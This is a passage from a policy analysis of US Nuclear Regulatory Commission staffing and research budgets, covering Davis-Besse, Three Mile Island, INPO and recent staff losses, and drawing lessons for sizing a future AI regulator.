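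A rough calculation shows how the staff are divided. Visiting specialists did most of the work on engineering, security, emergency preparedness and radiation, which together took about 800 hours per site. In the 1970s, regional inspectors spent a quarter of their time on site. If that were still true, 800 hours of inspection would require about 1.5 FTE. The two residents would cover the remaining 1,200 hours, each spending about 600 hours a year, less than a third of their paid time, on baseline procedures. The specialists and residents would together make up 3.5 FTE. Additional inspections, responses to events, performance assessment and program management would account for the other 1.7 FTE.

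The budget figures for the whole country are similar. If the 280 FTE for plant inspection include about 113 residents, they also include about 167 other people, or 1.5 for every resident. Adding supervisors and corporate support brings the total to about 457 FTE, or four for every resident. A plan that counts only the inspectors stationed on site would therefore cover about a quarter of the staff that the NRC's arrangement requires.

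The NRC sets its minimum of two residents per plant independently of inspection hours. When it cut baseline hours by 38 percent in 2026, it kept two residents at each plant, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. King took that number as a starting assumption and then looked for work to fill the residents' time, including some that specialists used to do. The agency values having someone on site who knows the plant and can respond to events, and it is willing to pay for that separately from the inspections residents complete.

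### Davis-Besse: when presence was not enough

Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant in Ohio, had resident inspectors throughout the years in which acid ate a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, this water leaked through cracks in a nozzle that passes through the vessel's steel lid. In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle discovered a cavity about the size of a football, where the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the coolant, at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, which it wasn't designed to do. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the top of the vessel, and its emergency cooling systems would have had to prevent a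 meltdown.

The residents had seen signs of the leak. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors knew boric acid kept fouling the air coolers inside the containment building. They also knew that rust-colored particles were clogging radiation monitor filters, which workers had to replace far more often than usual. According to the NRC's Inspector General, the company gave a resident a report describing boric acid deposits on the vessel head during a refueling shutdown in April 2000. The information did not reach managers at the regional office. The GAO concluded that the inspectors had not recognized how important the signs were and had not fully passed them on.

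Vacancies were part of the problem. An NRC task force that reviewed the incident found that Davis-Besse had only one resident for about a year in the late 1990s, and that regional office posts supporting the plant had also been empty. Managers at that office were busy with other plants that seemed to be in worse shape. But the site had two residents again by April 2000, when the clearest evidence appeared, so the resident vacancy cannot explain why nobody followed it up.

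The inspectors lacked a reason to be alarmed. The NRC and the industry knew that boric acid could corrode steel, but many engineers believed that on a hot vessel head it would dry into harmless crystals. Inspectors had little training on the subject, and their procedures did not include examining the head for corrosion. The NRC also regarded the company as a good performer, so it conducted fewer inspections and asked fewer hard questions. The task force concluded that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the company for neglecting safety problems, and both the industry and the NRC for failing to learn from leaks at other plants. The NRC had also failed to put together information it already had.

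No resident inspector could have prevented two other failures. In 2001 the company gave the NRC false information about its past inspections of the vessel head, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Also in 2001, after similar nozzles had cracked at other plants, NRC headquarters staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The Inspector General found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced the decision, and that the NRC had in effect demanded proof of danger before acting.

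This is awkward evidence for Premise 2, that more oversight staff improves safety. The agency had people in the right place at the right time, and they had the relevant document. But they needed someone who understood corrosion to see that document, and managers willing to act on the answer. A second resident in 1999 might still have noticed something, and a less stretched regional office might have asked more questions.

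The NRC currently tells inspectors not to track or analyze patterns in minor problems and leaves that work to the company, though residents may include minor problems in their twice-yearly review of how the company handles trends. This rule keeps inspectors focused on the most important problems. But at Davis-Besse, the warning consisted of several problems that each looked minor on its own, and the company's system for dealing with them had broken down.

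### What on-site inspection has caught

Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, is a more encouraging case. In 2010, NRC inspectors there found that the company's plan for a severe flood, which relied partly on workers stacking sandbags on top of narrow steel floodgates, would not protect essential equipment. The company disputed the finding, but the NRC graded it yellow, the second most serious of the four colors, and the company improved its defenses. In June 2011 the river flooded the land around the plant, and the essential equipment stayed dry. The water remained several feet below the level the plant was required to withstand, so the inspectors may not have prevented an accident that year, but they did find a serious weakness in time to correct it. They could recognize this weakness, unlike the corrosion at Davis-Besse, by asking whether a written plan would work.

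King reviewed ten years of findings from many plants under the procedure that checks how companies identify and fix their own problems. The procedure produced 972 findings, more than any other, and 12 of them were white. None of the 12 came from the team inspections the NRC carried out every two years. King concludes that residents and regional inspectors are more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and when they follow up selected issues.

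Twelve is a small number, and everyday inspection has many more chances to find something than a team that comes every other year. King was also arguing for dropping those team inspections. The same paper acknowledges that the NRC may miss some hidden faults without large teams examining a plant's design in depth.

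## The research budget: what independent expertise costs

Inspectors at Davis-Besse overlooked the boric acid partly because many engineers believed it would dry into harmless crystals on hot steel. Research can test beliefs like this, and the NRC budgets for it separately from inspection. For fiscal 2027 the agency has requested $54.8 million and 141 FTE for research across all its programs, about 6 percent of its budget and 5 percent of its staff. In 1986 research took about a quarter of the budget.

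### Why a regulator pays for its own research

Confirmatory research checks claims that a regulator's decision depends on, such as a company's calculation that its emergency cooling would work. Anticipatory research prepares the regulator for questions it has not yet had to answer, such as those about a new type of reactor. The law that created the NRC limited its research office to confirmatory work, but Congress widened the mandate in 1977 to cover improved safety systems. Edwin Lyman of the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group, recounted this history to the commissioners at the NRC's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001).

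In the National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986), a committee of outside experts explained why the companies that own nuclear plants would probably do too little safety research on their own. (The council shares the regulator's initials but belongs to the National Academies.) Research may not pay off, rivals soon learn the results, and a large experiment can cost more than one firm can afford.

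The committee still wanted industry to fund much of the research that regulation requires. It pointed out that the NRC can order companies to do studies, as it had for relief valve reliability. But the agency would need access to the facilities and raw data, outside review of the results, and enough expertise of its own to interpret them. The committee thought the NRC should pay for research itself where it could not otherwise protect its independence or get results in time, or where too little was known for it to specify what industry should study.

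The Department of Energy's representative at the 2001 briefing, Shane Johnson, took a different view. He argued that designers, operators and regulators understood the technology much better than they had three decades earlier. He concluded that making sure somebody did the right research mattered more than having the regulator do its own, and that the NRC should share more projects with industry and other governments.

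Lyman defended independent testing with the example of newer alloys for fuel tubes. The research office had information suggesting that some of them might turn brittle in an accident much faster than the older alloy, while the manufacturers had data suggesting there might be no problem. The office wanted to test samples itself, but according to Lyman the manufacturers were unenthusiastic about supplying them. Without samples, the NRC would have had to rely on data from the companies selling the product, so a regulator needs access to what it wants to study as well as a research budget.

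Researchers may also need protection from the regulator's own managers. Lyman relayed an account from Kenneth Bergeron, a retired Sandia National Laboratories researcher who had co-written a study of one type of containment building for the NRC. Bergeron said he spent four years resisting pressure to "whitewash the issues". This is one participant's version, but contractors do depend on the agency for their next contract.

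### What the research office produces

The office maintains computer codes that simulate accidents. A typical code divides the reactor and its pipes into many small volumes and calculates, moment by moment, how water, steam and heat move between them. If a company submits a calculation showing that its fuel would stay cool after a pipe broke, NRC staff can simulate the same accident with their own code and compare the results.

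In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. If chain *i* happens *f*ᵢ times a year and causes harm *C*ᵢ, the total risk is the sum of *f*ᵢ × *C*ᵢ over all the chains. The office maintains software and plant models for these calculations.

Much of the office's other work supplies the numbers for that sum. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Biennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* (2021) describes studies of fires, floods and past incidents, and methods for estimating how often operators make mistakes. Engineers also examine parts taken from working plants to learn how materials age. The committee, a panel of experts that advises the commissioners, noted that the computer codes need continual support. It also reported that staff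 shortages had affected the schedules for work on human error and for a full risk assessment of one site. The NRC therefore needs a permanent team to maintain these products.

### How research changed the rule on brittle reactor vessels

Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle. In some accidents, cold emergency water would pour into a hot vessel still under high pressure. The inner surface would start to shrink while the steel behind it stayed hot, and the stress could drive a small flaw through the wall. Engineers call this pressurized thermal shock. A vessel that split open might no longer hold the water that cools the fuel.

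In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that limited how brittle a reactor vessel could become before the company had to do more to justify running it. The limits rested on cautious assumptions about flaws in the steel and possible accidents. The research office later reexamined those assumptions by combining three specialties. Risk analysts estimated how often various accidents would chill a vessel, computer codes calculated the resulting temperatures and pressures, and fracture specialists worked out the chance that a flaw would break through. Dana Powers of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told an NRC briefing in 2001 that the work was among the best examples of such teamwork he had seen.

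The researchers concluded that the danger was much smaller than the 1985 limits implied. In January 2010 the NRC adopted an alternative rule that lets a vessel become more brittle if the company examines it and shows that its flaws are no worse than the researchers assumed. Palisades, the Michigan plant that the NRC has since cleared to restart, had one of the most brittle vessels in the country and was due to reach the old limit in 2017. The NRC approved the plant's use of the new rule in 2015.

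In this case, research led to a looser rule, and plant owners received the main financial benefit. The owners could have paid for similar calculations, but they had an obvious interest in the answer, and the NRC would have needed experts to check the work anyway. The case also complicates Premise 2, that more oversight staff increases safety, because these researchers mostly produced a more accurate estimate of an existing risk, which allowed a plant to keep running.

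### What the NRC spends on research

Research appears in six lines of the NRC budget. The table combines the three smallest.

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | $37.6m, 122 FTE | $42.6m, 99 FTE | $36.0m, 88 FTE |
| New reactors | $22.9m, 63 FTE | $19.1m, 57 FTE | $14.7m, 46 FTE |
| Spent fuel storage and transport | $2.6m, 3 FTE | $2.8m, 4 FTE | $2.7m, 4 FTE |
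| Other materials and waste | $1.1m, 3 FTE | $1.6m, 3 FTE | $1.4m, 3 FTE |
| Total | $64.2m, 191 FTE | $66.2m, 163 FTE | $54.8m, 141 FTE |

Research staff fall by 26 percent between the 2025 budget and the 2027 request, more than twice the agency-wide rate. The NRC says the latest cut to research for operating reactors is a way to concentrate on high-priority work. For new reactors, it is moving resources from preparatory research to licensing because it expects more applications.

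From the enacted 2025 budget to the 2027 request, funding for operating-reactor research falls 4 percent while research staff falls 28 percent, probably because the NRC is shifting work to contractors. For 2027, the NRC budgets about $239,000 for each supervisor and support employee in the operating-reactors line. At that rate, 88 researchers would cost $21 million, leaving $15 million, or about 40 percent of the research budget, for outside work and equipment. The same calculation for 2025 leaves about a quarter. However, the NRC spent $45.0 million on this research in 2025, well above the enacted figure, so the 2027 request is 20 percent below 2025 spending.

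### The long decline

The research program was once far larger. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to the 1986 report, gives figures for the NRC's first decade. It also lists an industry research budget in both current and 1985 dollars, which can be used to adjust the early NRC figures for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Research budget ($ million) | In 1985 dollars ($ million) |
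|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 52 | 98 |
| 1981 | 209 | 255 |
| 1986 | 108 | about 106 |
| 2027 (requested) | 55 | about 20 |

The last figure is based on a 2.5- to 3-fold rise in prices since 1985, depending on the index. On that basis, the 1981 program was 11 to 14 times as large as the one the NRC now proposes. The true difference may be larger because the 1986 figure, and probably the earlier ones, covers only contracts, while the 2027 figure includes NRC researchers' pay.

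Much of the 1981 peak came from one project, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho. This experimental reactor tested whether emergency cooling would work after a large pipe broke, and was the most expensive part of the NRC's research. The laboratory that ran it received 39 percent of the research money in 1981 and less than 18 percent in 1986, after the government decided to end the project. That laboratory's lost funding accounts for about 60 percent of the cut between those years. Research spending elsewhere fell by about 30 percent before adjusting for inflation.

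The NRC also canceled all its research on advanced reactors and reduced its work on waste, earth sciences and the health effects of radiation. It protected research on severe accidents, its priority since Three Mile Island, and doubled its spending on risk assessment. By 1986 the United States planned to close all its facilities for large experiments on current types of commercial reactor, according to the National Academies. The next budget fell by a further $26 million, and *1987 NRC budget*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear News, reported that most of the cut would fall on research contracts with national laboratories.

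In 2001 the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, said that research funding had been falling for more than a decade, even before adjusting for inflation. A panel of 17 outside experts had just examined whether the agency was spending enough. It looked at how the research office ranked its projects and which ones it could not afford, because it had decided that neither the size of past cuts nor research's share of the budget could answer the question. It estimated a shortfall of $4 million to $12 million a year. Twenty years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the program met the agency's needs. A smaller program can be adequate when earlier experiments have answered the biggest questions, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the NRC now does too little research.

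It has become harder for outsiders to judge the NRC's research program because it is reviewed less often. Congress used to require a review every year. The eighth was the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program* for fiscal 1986 and 1987. Such reviews could change spending. According to the NRC, when the committee later recommended ending four projects, the research office agreed to end two and adjusted its 2002 budget. By 2021 the committee was reviewing the program every two years and had proposed doing so every three.

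The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' most recent review of NRC safety research, in March 2025, covered 11 projects. The research office's acting director, Tappert (2025), welcomed the review in *Triennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* and looked forward to more. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the committee's work reduced to the legal minimum. The committee's *Summary Report* (2025) states that it will no longer review reactor safety research unless the commissioners ask.

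### Why research per reactor is a misleading ratio

The 2027 request comes to 0.93 research FTE and $379,000 per operating reactor. At that ratio, a country with ten reactors would have nine researchers, but they would need to study nearly the same questions about steel, fuel, fire and human error as they would for 95 reactors. Once the NRC has a code that simulates a broken pipe, using it for another reactor of the same type adds little to the cost.

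The size of the research program depends little on the number of operating reactors. The budget for new reactors includes 46 research FTE for designs that are mostly still unbuilt, so there are hardly any reactors to divide the staff by. The research budget also halved between 1981 and 1986, while the number of operating reactors was rising.

Research costs grow with variety. Each plant needs its own risk model, and existing codes may not cover a new fuel or cooling system. But these costs grow with the differences between technologies, whereas under Premise 3 the need for staff depends on the number of regulated entities.

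The NRC's fees reflect the same distinction, since the agency recovers research costs mainly through the annual fees that license holders share. Harold Ray, an executive at Southern California Edison, said at the 2001 briefing that this arrangement had caused the decline in research. Reactor owners resist paying for knowledge that mainly helps future reactors or the public. The expert panel recommended that Congress pay for more of the research from general funds.

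### What this means for AI

An AI regulator's research needs would depend mainly on how much remains unknown about AI, and very little on whether it oversaw three developers or eight. The NRC's present research budget is a poor guide because nuclear power is a mature field. Johnson argues that a well-understood technology needs less independent research, which implies that a poorly understood one needs more. The NRC's 1975 research budget is a closer match, because the agency was still paying for experiments to find out whether emergency cooling worked. That budget would be worth roughly $250 million to $300 million today.

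Even in 1975, nuclear engineers broadly agreed that they were trying to prevent fuel from overheating and radioactive material from escaping, and they could measure temperature, pressure and radiation. AI specialists do not yet have settled methods for measuring how dangerous a model is, and they would have to work out which chains of events lead to catastrophe before anyone could estimate *f*ᵢ or *C*ᵢ. A regulator cannot do much confirmatory research until it has a reliable way to test developers' claims, so an AI regulator would have to spend more of its early budget on developing such tests.

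Those tests may also become obsolete sooner than the NRC's codes. Water and steel behave as they did in 1975, so engineers can keep improving a reactor code for decades. A test designed for one generation of AI models may reveal little about the next. The cost would still depend little on the number of developers, but the regulator would have to pay much of it again as the technology changed.

An AI regulator would spend less than a nuclear regulator on some things. It would not need a test reactor, and it could draw on research by universities and developers. It could also order developers to carry out studies, under the conditions that the National Research Council set out for nuclear companies. It would still need access to the models, enough computing power to test them, and staff able to recognize a misleading result.

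The 2001 panel's method is a better way to set the budget than any ratio. The regulator would list the questions it must answer, decide which ones it can safely leave to others, and estimate the cost of answering the rest. If developers paid for that work through fees, a handful of companies would share the bill, and each would have a much stronger incentive to keep it small than the owner of one of 95 reactors does.

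## How the NRC grew after Three Mile Island

In fiscal 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had 43 staff per operating reactor, compared with 27 in its latest budget request. The ratio peaked at 47 in 1981 and fell to 29 by 1990, mainly because new reactors opened faster than the agency grew. This history is the best available test of Premise 1, that the NRC's size reflects what overseeing a dangerous facility requires.

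### What the regulator had missed

Three Mile Island is a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Before dawn on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the cooling system. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because of a gauge reading, the operators also thought the system was too full, and they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

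Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where inspectors would later overlook the corroding vessel head. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, and operators misread the same kind of gauge and turned off the emergency pumps. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only about 9 percent of full power, and the fuel was not damaged.

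Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors. One of its engineers urged the company to warn other owners, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In January 1978, an NRC reviewer circulated an internal note about the risk that operators would stop the pumps too soon. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months raising concerns about Davis-Besse and took them to two of the commissioners six days before the accident. Some NRC staff had seen the danger, but the agency had no office responsible for collecting such warnings and acting on them.

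GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident, including faulty equipment, poor designs and inadequate training, and had considered most of them unimportant.

The NRC's licensing exams had not exposed the weaknesses in operators' training. The operators at Three Mile Island had scored above the national average, according to *Energy*, a Time article on the presidential inquiry. But the exams put little emphasis on understanding how a reactor works, and operators did not need a minimum level of education.

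### What the inquiries blamed

President Carter appointed a commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, that reported in October 1979. The NRC hired an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead a separate inquiry, which reported in January 1980.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. One of the NRC's own commissioners said the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry. The report also criticized how the NRC handled safety problems that affected several plants. Once the agency labeled such a problem "generic", it could finish licensing a plant without solving it.

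Kemeny mostly proposed reorganizing the NRC. The *Commission Recommendations* called for a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the President could dismiss, to replace the five commissioners. The administrator and the main offices would work in one building or group of buildings. One of the administrator's main tasks would be to make sure those offices shared what they learned from research, inspections and operating experience.

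The NRC analyzed the proposal and expected substantial effects, because a group of commissioners would no longer make the final decisions on licenses and rules. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power through a 1980 reorganization plan.

Rogovin's inquiry was even harsher about management, describing an agency that hardly anyone was managing. It too called for the NRC to pay more attention to operating plants. GAO, Congress's auditor, reached a similar view in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*. It called the NRC's performance over its first five years complacent and blamed the commissioners, who had set no measurable goals and had not controlled how the agency made policy.

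These criticisms are about how the NRC used its staff, and hiring more people would not have answered them, though some of the remedies did require people. The NRC set up an office to collect and analyze reports of equipment failures and operator errors, work that nobody had been responsible for after the 1977 incident. The agency also needed more inspectors at plants and more demanding exams for operators.

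### The Action Plan

In May 1980 the NRC published its program of reforms, the TMI Action Plan (NUREG-0660), which covered changes at the agency as well as in the industry. NUREG-0737, published that November, specified what companies had to do and by when. Each plant needed an engineer on every shift who could advise the operators in an emergency. Companies had to install instruments that showed whether relief valves were actually open and whether the core had enough cooling. They also had to review their control room designs, rewrite their emergency procedures and set up centers for managing an accident.

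These requirements also made work for the NRC. Reviewers had to judge each company's solution, and inspectors had to check the result at the plant. With about 70 reactors in operation, one new requirement could lead to dozens of reviews.

The NRC estimated how many staff it needed before it had finished choosing the reforms in the Action Plan. It submitted its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) to Congress in January, four months before the plan came out. The agency acknowledged that it was still drafting the plan and warned that it might need still more people to carry it out. The request was therefore an early guess, made under pressure, at what the reforms would cost.

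### Staff and reactors, year by year

The 1979 staff and budget figures in this table come from the NRC's fiscal 1981 budget. The rest come from a statistical digest the agency published in 1992.

| Fiscal year | Staff | Operating reactors | Staff per reactor | Budget ($ million) | Budget in 1980 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2,841 | 66 | 43.0 | 327 | |
| 1980 | 3,066 | 67 | 45.8 | 400 | 400 |
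| 1981 | 3,300 | 70 | 47.1 | 441 | 403 |
| 1982 | 3,325 | 72 | 46.2 | 466 | 401 |
| 1983 | 3,303 | 74 | 44.6 | 465 | 385 |
| 1984 | 3,416 | 82 | 41.7 | 466 | 370 |
| 1985 | 3,491 | 89 | 39.2 | 444 | 341 |
| 1986 | 3,491 | 95 | 36.7 | 400 | 299 |
| 1987 | 3,369 | 102 | 33.0 | 401 | 290 |
| 1988 | 3,250 | 108 | 30.1 | 393 | 273 |
| 1989 | 3,180 | 109 | 29.2 | 420 | 276 |
| 1990 | 3,195 | 111 | 28.8 | 439 | 281 |
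| 1991 | 3,240 | 111 | 29.2 | 465 | 287 |

The staff figures are permanent positions at the end of the year through 1981 and FTE ceilings from 1982. The staff the agency used can differ from the ceiling. In 1982 it used 3,468 FTE, 143 more than the ceiling in the table, according to the NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983). That would put the ratio at 48 instead of 46. Small changes from one year to the next therefore mean little, but the fall over the decade is far too large for the change of units to explain.

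The 1979 figure is a reasonable baseline, even though fiscal 1979 ended six months after the accident. Year-end staff in the NRC's technical offices was less than 1 percent above the average for the year, so the agency had barely begun to expand.

The NRC was already growing well before Three Mile Island. The digest's staff series starts in 1980, so spending is a better guide to this earlier growth. Without adjusting for inflation, research spending roughly tripled from 1975 to 1979, and it made up almost half of the 1979 budget. The number of operating reactors had risen from 51 to 66.

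The NRC's staff grew by 459, or 16 percent, between 1979 and 1981. Compared with 1979, the agency had 650 more staff in 1985 and 354 more in 1990, so about half of the peak increase remained at the end of the decade. But its budget fell by 30 percent after inflation between 1980 and 1990, largely because of cuts to research contracts.

NRC staff per reactor fell by a third between 1979 and 1990, because the number of reactors rose by 68 percent while staff rose by 12 percent. A benchmark based on the NRC would have been 47 staff per reactor in 1981 but 29 in 1990, although reactors had not become proportionately easier to oversee. The familiar figure of about thirty per reactor dates from the late 1980s, when many new plants opened but the agency had stopped growing.

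### Separating the causes

The 1979 ratio is high partly because it leaves out reactors still under construction, which the NRC also had to review and inspect. These included the reactors that opened in the 1980s and raised the number in operation by 45. Counting them from the start, for a total of 111 reactors in every year, gives 26 staff per reactor in 1979, 31 at the peak in 1985 and 29 in 1990. By this measure, the lasting increase after the accident was modest, at about three people per reactor. This still overstates the 1979 ratio, because it omits reactors that the NRC was overseeing then but companies later canceled.

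The fiscal 1980 budget, which the NRC had been preparing since the middle of 1978, suggests roughly how the agency would have grown without the accident. Excluding the money the NRC requested after the accident, the budget came to $363 million. That matches a White House budget office figure in the NRC's *Transcript of Discussion of Final Budget Markup* (1980), which records a meeting held before the accident. The $363 million was 11 percent more than the 1979 budget, but prices were rising about 9 percent a year, so the NRC was heading for very little real growth. After the accident, it asked for another $54 million, including $49 million for new work, and ended up with $400 million.

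The NRC told the White House that its needs were "predominantly influenced by TMI". Its staffing request for 1981 shows where it wanted to add staff.

| Program | Staff at end of 1979 | Requested for 1981 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and enforcement | 727 | 947 | 220 |
| Reactor licensing and review | 605 | 722 | 117 |
| Nuclear materials, waste and safeguards | 263 | 335 | 72 |
| Management and administration | 708 | 753 | 45 |
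| Technical support | 250 | 294 | 44 |
| Standards | 134 | 161 | 27 |
| Research | 154 | 178 | 24 |
| Total | 2,841 | 3,390 | 549 |

Inspection and enforcement accounts for 40 percent of the increase, and much of that was for resident inspectors. The resident program began before the accident, so the NRC would have needed more residents anyway. *Is It Working* reported that by 1979 the NRC was planning to expand from the first 20 residents to 174 by the end of fiscal 1981. If every additional resident had been a new employee, they would have made up 154 of the 549 extra staff. The actual number was probably lower, because some residents came from the regional offices. The accident mostly affected how fast the program grew and how many residents each site received.

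The 117 extra staff for licensing and review were to deal with a backlog of decisions about operating plants and with the reforms that followed the accident. New plants were also waiting for licenses. Of the reactors still listed in its 1992 digest, the NRC licensed none to operate in 1979 and only two in 1980. Some of the increase elsewhere had little to do with Three Mile Island. The materials program needed people to prepare for a national repository for nuclear waste. Six of the new administrative posts were for contract specialists, because congressional auditors had criticized the NRC for awarding too many contracts without competition.

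The accident is a weaker explanation for the second rise, from 3,303 staff in 1983 to 3,491 in 1985. Those were busy years for licensing. The number of operating reactors grew by 15 in that period and by another 19 over the next three years. Serious problems with construction quality at several plants also added to the work. Once most of the new reactors had licenses, the staff shrank again.

The NRC also moved people closer to the plants. In 1982 it had 2,686 FTE at headquarters and 782 in the regions. Ten years later it had 2,292 at headquarters and 1,043 in the field, of whom 181 were residents. Part of this shift came from moving licensing work to the regional offices. Still, field staff grew by a third while the agency as a whole shrank slightly, a change that the whole-agency ratio doesn't reflect.

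### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident at any one plant could close every plant. The Kemeny Commission had also urged the industry to set its own standards and check that companies met them.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching how people work, and INPO then grades the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO also accredits training programs and circulates lessons from incidents, so a company that had an incident like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977 would now be expected to share it.

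By about 2010 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had roughly 400 staff, including some on loan from its members, or about four for each American reactor. None of them appear in the NRC's staff figures. INPO's ratio is close to the 4.8 FTE per reactor that the NRC's current plant inspections take, including supervisors and overhead. The two organizations do different work, so their numbers can't be added to give a total for inspection. But counting only government employees leaves out a large part of the oversight that American reactors receive.

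In its 1983 budget, the NRC listed INPO's evaluations among the private efforts it planned to use to avoid duplicating work. The NRC may therefore have been able to restrain its staffing in the 1980s partly because the industry was doing more.

INPO's influence also depended on the NRC. The institute keeps its evaluations confidential and cannot close a plant. It had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company did not make the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's directors, and senior executives soon left. An industry body may work best when a regulator with enforcement power backs it, so INPO probably could not have replaced the NRC's staff.

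### Was the larger staff needed all along?

The NRC showed signs of strain before the accident. In June 1978, its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told the other commissioners that a budget review had found "crunches" developing, according to the NRC's *Discussion of Resource Allocations* (1978). When the accident happened, the agency had to pull people away from essential work to respond. It also had a backlog of decisions about operating plants, which fits Kemeny's finding that new plants were getting most of the attention.

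NRC staff who reviewed plant designs had also complained before the accident. In a survey in *Need for Additional Improvements*, a report by Congress's auditors, a large majority thought either that some important safety items were not being reviewed or that lack of time was limiting their work. Yet almost 97 percent considered plant designs adequate or more cautious than necessary.

Three Mile Island exposed a problem that reviewers' confidence in designs did not address, so the 97 percent doesn't settle whether the NRC was already big enough. The reactor's emergency pumps worked, but the operators turned them down because of their training and what they saw on their instruments. The survey suggests that reviewers were confident about the hardware but short of time for other work, and the accident showed that some of that work mattered.

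Much of the increase lasted, which is also evidence that the NRC needed the extra staff. Public alarm fades, and the Reagan administration wanted to cut staffing costs across the government. In January 1983 the NRC planned to shrink from 3,468 FTE to 3,325 by 1985, but its 1985 ceiling was 3,491. However, agencies often keep staff after the original reason for hiring them has passed, and the rush of new licenses gave the NRC another reason to keep them.

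Some critics thought that even the larger NRC was too weak. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the agency had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that companies said they had made, or about three and a half for each of the 110 reactors then in operation. A lawyer at Public Citizen, commenting on the findings, wrote that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do its job. The lawyer did not say which, and the difference matters for Premise 1 because only a lack of resources would mean that the agency needed more people. Some of the unverified improvements may also have been working well.

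There are two reasons to think the response went too far. First, the inquiries mostly blamed weak management and misplaced priorities. The warnings from Davis-Besse had already reached people inside the NRC, and a better-run agency of the same size might have acted on them. Second, the NRC asked for hundreds of people before it had decided what they would do.

The NRC soon had doubts about how much it was demanding. By 1983 it was ranking its unresolved safety issues so that it could drop the minor ones, and it was introducing controls on new requirements for existing plants. It also reduced the number of resident inspectors it planned for each operating site, from at least two in the 1981 budget to only one in the 1983 budget. By 1992 the minimum was two again. The number would probably not have changed so easily if it had been a firm estimate of what safety required.

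Later events also weaken the link between the NRC's size and its workload. Power Magazine's *Lawmakers Press for Smaller, More Efficient NRC* describes a congressional hearing at which Representative Bill Flores of Texas compared 2005 with projections for 2016. He estimated that the agency's activity had fallen by about 38 percent while its headcount had grown by 21 percent. Flores was arguing for cuts, and the result depends on how one weights different kinds of work. But the NRC had hired people to review an expected wave of new reactors, most of which never came. RadWaste Monitor reported in 2018 that the agency had since cut more than 500 posts. Those posts reflected a forecast about the nuclear business and had little to do with how dangerous the existing reactors were.

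The evidence that the NRC needed more staff is strongest for particular jobs. Before 1979, it did too little to study operating experience and examine operators, and its staff spent too little time at plants. The evidence is much weaker for the total number of staff. Nobody at the time estimated how many people those jobs would take and then built the agency to match, and the number of staff per reactor fell by a third within a decade for reasons unrelated to risk. That fall doesn't show that the NRC was overstaffed in 1981, because much of its work then was on reactors that had not yet opened. Premise 1 is therefore a better guide to what kinds of work a regulator should staff than to how many people it should hire.

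## Staff losses and inspection cuts since 2024

Between July 2024 and June 2026, the NRC lost about 500 more employees than it hired, or roughly one in six of its staff. In July 2026 it also began inspecting reactors under a revised program that takes about 40 percent fewer hours. If more oversight staff improves safety, as Premise 2 states, plants should eventually become less safe. It is too soon to tell whether they have, but the NRC defended the inspection cuts with 25 years of safety data, and the dispute over those data bears on whether the premise is true.

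### Who left

The figure of 500 comes from GAO's September 2026 report *Nuclear Power*. Most of those who left had chosen to retire. NRC officials and most of the others GAO interviewed said departures and competition from industry had affected the agency more in recent years.

The losses were heaviest in the winter of 2025–2026. Of the 357 people who left in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, 289 left between October and March, when the agency hired only 17. From April to June, according to the NRC, 68 people left and 55 joined. Those 55 may include the about 50 summer interns the agency had taken on by the end of May. If so, it recruited almost no permanent staff that spring.

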